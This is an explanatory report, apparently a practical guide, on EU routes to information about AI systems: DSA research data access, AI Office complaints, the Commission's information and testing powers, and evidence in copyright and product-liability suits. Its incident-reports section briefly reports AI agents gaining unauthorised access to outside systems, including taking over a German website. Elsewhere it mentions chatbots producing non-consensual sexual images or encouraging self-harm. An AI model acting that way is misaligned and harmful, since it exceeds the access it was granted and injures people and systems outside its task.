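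Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, are part of Google Search, which is also on the list. The Gemini app is not on the list. Meta AI appears inside Facebook and Instagram, so the same reasoning should apply to it there, though the Commission does not seem to have said so publicly. Researchers have no right under the DSA to data about Anthropic's Claude or Mistral's chatbot.

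### The two kinds of access

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator, through an EU portal |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision, which it can extend |
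| Publication | No specific duty | Results must be free to the public |

Both kinds of applicant must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They can request only the data they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. A team could request data to study whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but not simply to learn how OpenAI built its latest model.

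### The Commission's decision against X

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data. The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when a US House committee posted a partly redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe X as making little effort to comply. For the first five months after the duty to give researchers access took effect, X had no process for assessing their applications and granted none. It later said that three employees worked on them part-time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications.

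X also steered rejected researchers towards its paid service, where equivalent access cost at least $5,000 a month. The Commission decided that a platform can't use prices to restrict research access in this way. A platform also can't reject researchers because they have no institutional affiliation or live outside the EU. An American studying election interference worldwide can qualify if the work helps explain risks to European elections.

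The part of the Commission's decision on X most relevant to AI concerns scraping. X's terms of use banned it, and the Commission found such a ban "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12) when it applies to qualified researchers. These researchers don't need advance permission to scrape, although a platform may block them until they show that they qualify. The decision binds only X, but OpenAI's terms also prohibit automated extraction of ChatGPT's output. Researchers will have a good argument against that ban once OpenAI's duties start in January 2027.

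The Commission gave X until mid-April 2026 to submit an action plan. It is unclear how much X has changed since. The decision also did not settle how a researcher should challenge an unfounded refusal. The Commission invites complaints but does not rule on individual ones, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's own research service. A researcher who needs data before an election may therefore have to sue.

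### Democracy Reporting International's lawsuits

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, has sued X twice. In the first case, it sought figures on the reach of posts about Germany's election of 23 February 2025. On 6 February, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data, according to Brussels Signal's *Berlin NGOs sue Musk’s X over German election data access* (2025), but lifted the order after a hearing.

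The court thought DRI had waited too long to sue, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. All three work for DRI or for GFF, the civil rights group that supported the case. German courts grant urgent orders only to people who act quickly, typically within a month or two. But on 13 May 2025 the court accepted DRI's argument that researchers could bring such a case in Germany.

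DRI moved faster before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. It applied to X on 5 November 2025, X refused on 12 December, and DRI went to court five days later. A different judge at the same court ruled that DRI had to sue in Ireland, where X has its European base. Litigation there is expensive enough to deter most research projects.

The Berlin Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 17 February 2026, almost eight weeks before the vote. It ordered X to provide public posts, profiles and figures on likes and shares until 30 June, with no quota. The order took effect immediately, according to Cyprus Mail's *German court orders X to share data on Hungary’s election content* (2026).

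The court treated the refusal as comparable to a tort (a civil wrong), so DRI could sue where it planned to do the research. It held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves. X had argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation. The court rejected both arguments because the law allows civil society groups to do research and doesn't bar those with political aims.

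This is the best precedent researchers have, but it came in urgent proceedings, and X has applied to make DRI bring a full case. Other German courts may disagree. As of October 2026, the EU's courts had not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). No later ruling in DRI's dispute appears to be public.

### How to apply for internal data

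Applications for internal data go to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the DSA. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that governs the procedure, and the act took effect on 29 October.

Researchers apply through the DSA data access portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the company's country always makes the decision. For X, Google, Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and the same should be true of OpenAI, whose European company is in Dublin. The regulator's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, encourages EU researchers to apply in their own country first because the regulator expects so many applications. The regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish.

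Applicants should first check whether public data would be enough. They then have to justify each type of data and the period it covers, and explain how they will protect it. If the request includes personal data, they may also need a data protection impact assessment. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but applicants can ask for data that isn't listed.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the form of access. The company may have to transfer the data, or it may let researchers analyse it in a secure environment without taking a copy. A researcher who applies for data about ChatGPT in mid-January 2027 could wait until early May for the coordinator's decision.

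Under Article 40, the company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial concerns are a reason to change the form of access, not an automatic reason to refuse it. So if OpenAI called its citation data a trade secret, the coordinator could have the researchers work in a secure environment.

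The company can also propose mediation, which the coordinator may decline. Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* obliges the company to provide the data once the regulator issues a reasoned request. According to the law firm Matheson, a company that thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data can appeal under the same Act, but it has little time to do so.

### What the first applications have produced

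Nobody had obtained internal data this way by mid-September 2026, more than ten months after the portal opened. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators had approved no applications. No approval seems to have become public since. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly about social media, with some about AI features.

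In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on the first day to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts, reports of content, and TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it did not meet five of the seven conditions.

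Some failures were about paperwork. The team's three members worked at two Dutch universities, but their proof of this was in a language the Irish regulator doesn't accept. More serious failures included weak justifications for the data and period requested. The team had prepared the application like a request for research funding and concluded that it should have treated it as a legal procedure, with the university's lawyers and data protection officer involved from the start. Later applicants should do better because they can consult the Irish regulator's guidance, which was published after the team applied.

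AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the clearest AI-related application. In October 2025, the Berlin non-profit requested data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI summary. It argues that lost traffic could put reliable news sources out of business. Its own searches had produced summaries that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he left office, but outside testing couldn't show how many readers publishers were losing.

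AlgorithmWatch applied through the German coordinator, and no outcome appears to be public. The case may also clarify who can apply. Weller described this route as open only to academic institutions, but AlgorithmWatch reads the rules as covering non-commercial research organisations in general.

### What researchers could learn about a model

Public data would be most useful for studying Grok, because it answers many questions in posts that anyone on X can read. Researchers could collect hundreds of thousands of these answers and measure how often Grok repeats a false claim about an election and how far the answers spread. ChatGPT gives most of its answers in private, and it is unclear whether an answer counts as "publicly accessible" if anyone could get it by typing the same question. If it does, the Commission's position on scraping would protect researchers who automatically send ChatGPT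 thousands of test questions.

Internal data could show what happens to real users. Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT misinforms Polish voters. It could ask OpenAI for:

- monthly counts of election-related searches in Polish;
- the websites that ChatGPT cited most often in its answers, and how it ranked them;
- the results of OpenAI's own tests of election answers in Polish;
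- figures on users' complaints about those answers, before and after any fix.

None of this requires anyone's chat history, so the request is easier to justify. It would also show how the product behaves for people in one country, which the public can't learn from a system card. Researchers could take the same approach to recommender systems, which choose the posts a user sees. For example, they could ask X how often its system recommends Grok's posts compared with those of human users.

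Companies will probably try to narrow such requests. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that platforms prefer to interpret it as ready-made, anonymous statistics. A written risk assessment or notes from a safety test may not fit that description, though Article 40 does not exclude them.

Training data is much harder to obtain. The DSA's recitals mention it among the things regulators may need for their own supervision, but not in connection with researchers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that training data affects the quality of the information ChatGPT gives people, so it has some bearing on systemic risk. That might support a request for the share of news text in each language, but it would hardly justify a request for the whole dataset, which would contain enormous amounts of personal data and other people's copyrighted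 work.

Researchers are even less likely to get model weights. They can usually study a chatbot's effects on users without the weights, so they would struggle to show that they need them, and a leak would give away the company's main product. A platform that runs its chatbot on another company's model may not have the weights to share.

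## Complaints, court orders and regulators' own information requests

When a developer ignores or refuses a request, the requester can complain to the AI Office or sue the developer. The AI Office can demand almost anything a developer knows about its model, but it doesn't have to show the complainant what it receives. A court can order the developer to give evidence to the person suing it, who can usually use that evidence only in the lawsuit.

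### The AI Office's three channels

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | What to send | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool (Article 85 AI Act) | People and organisations with grounds to suspect a breach | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT | The country where the incident happened and a detailed description | No |
| Channel for downstream providers (Article 89(2)) | Those who build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model | The model developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | A signed form with reasons, and evidence if possible | No |
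| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises | Harmful practices and breaches of the Act | A report, with documents if possible | Yes |

An ordinary user needs the general tool. For example, the revised AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. A woman who finds that Grok has made such an image of her can complain to the AI Office, because Grok is part of X, a very large platform. She should include the image, the date and, if she has it, the prompt. The Office may refer her complaint to a national authority, but only with her consent, according to PPC Land. If the AI Office doesn't supervise the company that owns the system, she has to complain to the national authority herself.

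Downstream providers can complain to the European Commission about a developer's copyright policy, training summary, cybersecurity and incident reports, as well as about documentation they were entitled to receive. They can email the complaint form in any official EU language. Article 89(2) requires the complaint to name the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and explain which provisions the developer broke. A complaint about missing documentation should include the downstream provider's request, any reply, and a list of the Annex XII items it did not receive.

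The **whistleblower tool** is for insiders, who can answer the AI Office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are. An employee who goes straight to a journalist takes a greater risk. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public mainly when an official report has led to no proper action, the danger is imminent, or reporting officially would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

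### What a complainant is entitled to

The AI Act does not entitle anyone to a decision on their complaint. A downstream provider that complains gets a reference number, and the AI Office tells it if the complaint is ineligible or outside the Office's remit. Under competition law, by contrast, the Commission can reject a formal complaint only by issuing a decision that the complainant can challenge in court.

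The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs formal cases against developers of general-purpose models, gives downstream providers one limited right to comment. If the Commission opened a case because of their complaint and wants to close it without a fine, it must first let them comment. But the Commission doesn't have to open a case when it receives a complaint. A complainant who hears nothing for months can ask the European Ombudsman to look into the delay.

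Only the accused developer can see the Commission's file, and only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. The developer then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to the developer. They can't see the Commission's internal documents, however.

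A complainant who wants the same documents has to make a document request, and the new regulation may make that harder. The Commission can now cite detailed rules on access to the file to argue for a presumption against disclosure, which the EU courts accepted for merger files because of similar rules. This argument is good for documents the Commission collected for a formal case, but much weaker for a model report that a developer filed months before any case began.

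The regulation also helps applicants by letting the Commission require a company to provide a non-confidential version of each document, with a short description of everything it removed. If the company doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the whole document as non-confidential. Applicants should ask for these versions by name, since the company has already decided what it can safely reveal. The Commission may still withhold them while the case is open.

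### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's model documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn the developer about fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a demand. The public can't, but a researcher could send the panel evidence of a dangerous flaw.

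Article 92 lets the Commission run its own tests on a model if the developer's answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under the implementing regulation, it can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer doesn't learn which tests officials ran. Outside experts can do the testing, and the Commission must check whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months.

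With these powers, the Commission can obtain far more than an individual can, but the regulation does not require it to publish test results. The regulation does let the Commission ask companies to mark the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish at least some decisions.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to a model. The maximum is the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million, as Stan explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million.

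Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. A developer that has been slow to publish a training summary therefore can't assume the Commission has run out of time to fine it.

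### The requests of 24 August 2026

The Commission first used these powers three weeks after it got them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, and describes two sets of questions.

The first set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen said not every developer received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

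The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the training summary template or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. He reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The word "simple" seems to have legal significance. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine for not replying only after the second request.

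Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the questions or any answers, or to have fined anyone under these rules.

The requests may still have produced some public information, since the easiest way for a developer to answer questions about a missing training summary is to publish one. The AI Accountability Lab's count of these summaries roughly doubled between August and December. Some of the increase must come from new models and better searching, so nobody can say how many summaries the Commission's letters prompted.

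A journalist could start by requesting the blank questionnaire. If the Commission sent much the same copyright questions to more than 30 companies, the questions are very unlikely to contain any one company's trade secrets. The companies have also already read the questions, which would weaken any argument by the Commission that releasing them would harm an investigation.

### Incident reports

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about a series of incidents in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, but the public has learned nothing of substance about the companies' answers.

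It knows little more about OpenAI's report on the dormant German website its agents took over, and does not even know when the Commission received it. The date matters because Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

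It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm. Article 55 covers models on the market, but companies also run unreleased models internally. If OpenAI reported the incident voluntarily, the Commission has a better argument that disclosure would discourage cooperation.

An applicant could therefore begin by requesting the date and the covering message, which should contain few secrets. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. Those measures are a good subject for a second request, because the public can't judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem without knowing what it promised.

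### The energy complaint

A document may also lack the information a requester wants because nobody required the developer to record it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, thinks the Code of Practice causes this problem for information about energy use.

Annex XI of the Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. *Energy and resource efficiency*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that developers who don't know the figure can base it on the computing resources they used. The Code's documentation form also lets a signatory state what kind of information it lacks, instead of giving a figure, if it can't estimate the energy used in training because a supplier of computing or hardware hasn't provided critical information.

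Lagodinsky called this a loophole in July 2025 and asked the Commission to fix it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. That October, he complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violates the text of the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

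Lagodinsky's reading of the Act is convincing. Suppose a company rented 20,000 chips for 60 days and knows only that each draws about one kilowatt. That makes 20 megawatts for 1,440 hours, or 28,800 megawatt-hours, and adding a fifth for cooling gives about 35,000. The result could be well off, since chips don't always run at full power, but the Act requires only an estimate. A developer that knows how much computing it used can nearly always produce one. The exception makes more sense for a developer whose cloud provider won't reveal which chips it used, but such a developer could ask for this information in its contract.

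The Commission's defence is partly right, because it did not write the Code alone and can't simply rewrite it. But a voluntary code can't cancel a legal duty. The Commission could use Article 91 to demand an estimate from a company that had left the figure out, even if the form allows the omission. Fining that company would be awkward, though, because the Act lets developers rely on the Code to show that they comply.

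The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond to Lagodinsky's specific concerns and explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to formally approve the Code, a step that would give it "general validity" across the EU (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

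She closed the inquiry on 8 October. The title of her announcement, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), reflects her limited power. She can encourage the Commission but can't change the Code. The Commission does not seem to have announced any change to the form since. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has separately commissioned a study on how to measure AI's energy use, which could lead to an energy and emissions label. A label would help the public more than a corrected form, because developers give their energy figures only to the authorities.

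The exception in the Code makes these figures harder to obtain under the Aarhus Regulation, because the Commission can't release an estimate that the developer never made. An applicant should also ask for any statement about missing energy data, which would at least show which developers used the exception.

A second inquiry concerned the technical standards that companies can follow to show that high-risk AI systems comply with the Act. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about how the Commission ensures that CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that write the standards, work openly and include a range of interests. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case record accompanying a reply from the European Commission (2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process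 more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced.

### Evidence in copyright lawsuits

A publisher that can't get a clear answer from a developer about training data may have to sue. Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights (2004/48/EC) lets a court order the other side to produce evidence. The publisher must first present enough reasonably available evidence to support its claim, then specify the evidence it wants from the developer. The court must protect confidential information, for instance by showing it only to lawyers or an independent expert.

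A publisher whose server logs show a developer's crawler fetching 12,000 articles is in a good position to seek a court order. It could ask for the developer's records of visits to its domain over the same period and for a list of the publisher's pages in the training data. A request for the whole dataset would probably fail, because almost none of it concerns the publisher. A freelance writer who has no logs, and whose work the model doesn't reproduce, may not have enough evidence to get any order.

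If the publisher fears that the developer will delete the records, it can ask the court before suing to order that they be preserved. The publisher may have to pay a deposit, and the order lapses if it doesn't sue in time.

A case brought by GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, shows that a rightsholder can win without access to the company's internal records. GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour and also ordered OpenAI to give it information about the use of the lyrics. That information helps GEMA calculate damages but does not give the public a list of the other songs in the training data.

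American courts allow much broader searches before a trial. In the lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data on secure computers, and the court ordered it to provide 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The public saw none of this material directly, but court papers do sometimes become public. In January 2025, filings in a lawsuit by American authors revealed that Meta had used LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, to train its models. No EU information request seems to have uncovered anything comparable about a developer's training data.

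A US law known as Section 1782 lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit, including European companies, ask a US federal court for evidence from a company in that court's district. The judge can refuse, and hiring lawyers in two countries is expensive, so this is realistic mainly for large publishers and collecting societies.

### Evidence about a harmful product

The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 gives injured people a similar right and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so no court can have used it yet. Unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no equivalent rule on evidence.

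Under Article 9, an injured person must present enough facts and evidence to make their claim for compensation plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a way that people can understand, which is useful with AI because few claimants could make use of unexplained test logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise.

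Suppose a teenager suffers serious psychological harm after a chatbot released in 2027 repeatedly encourages him to hurt himself. His family has the conversations and a doctor's diagnosis. They could ask for the company's test results on self-harm, earlier complaints about the same behaviour, and the record of any decision to release the chatbot despite those results and complaints. Journalists want very similar internal safety evidence from model reports.

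But the right applies only to the kinds of harm the directive covers, which are death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. Purely financial losses aren't covered, so someone who lost money by following a chatbot's bad investment advice can't use the directive. A company can't claim for its own losses either. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let people seek evidence about high-risk systems before suing, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

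EU countries must also write the new rules into their own law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Even a successful claimant may be unable to share what they learn. Article 9 requires courts to protect trade secrets, and a judge may limit who can read a document or attend part of a hearing. By contrast, a document the Commission releases under Regulation 1049/2001 is available to everyone. A journalist following a lawsuit can look for the judgment and anything said in open court, but in many EU countries she cannot see the evidence. If the company settles, there may be no judgment either.
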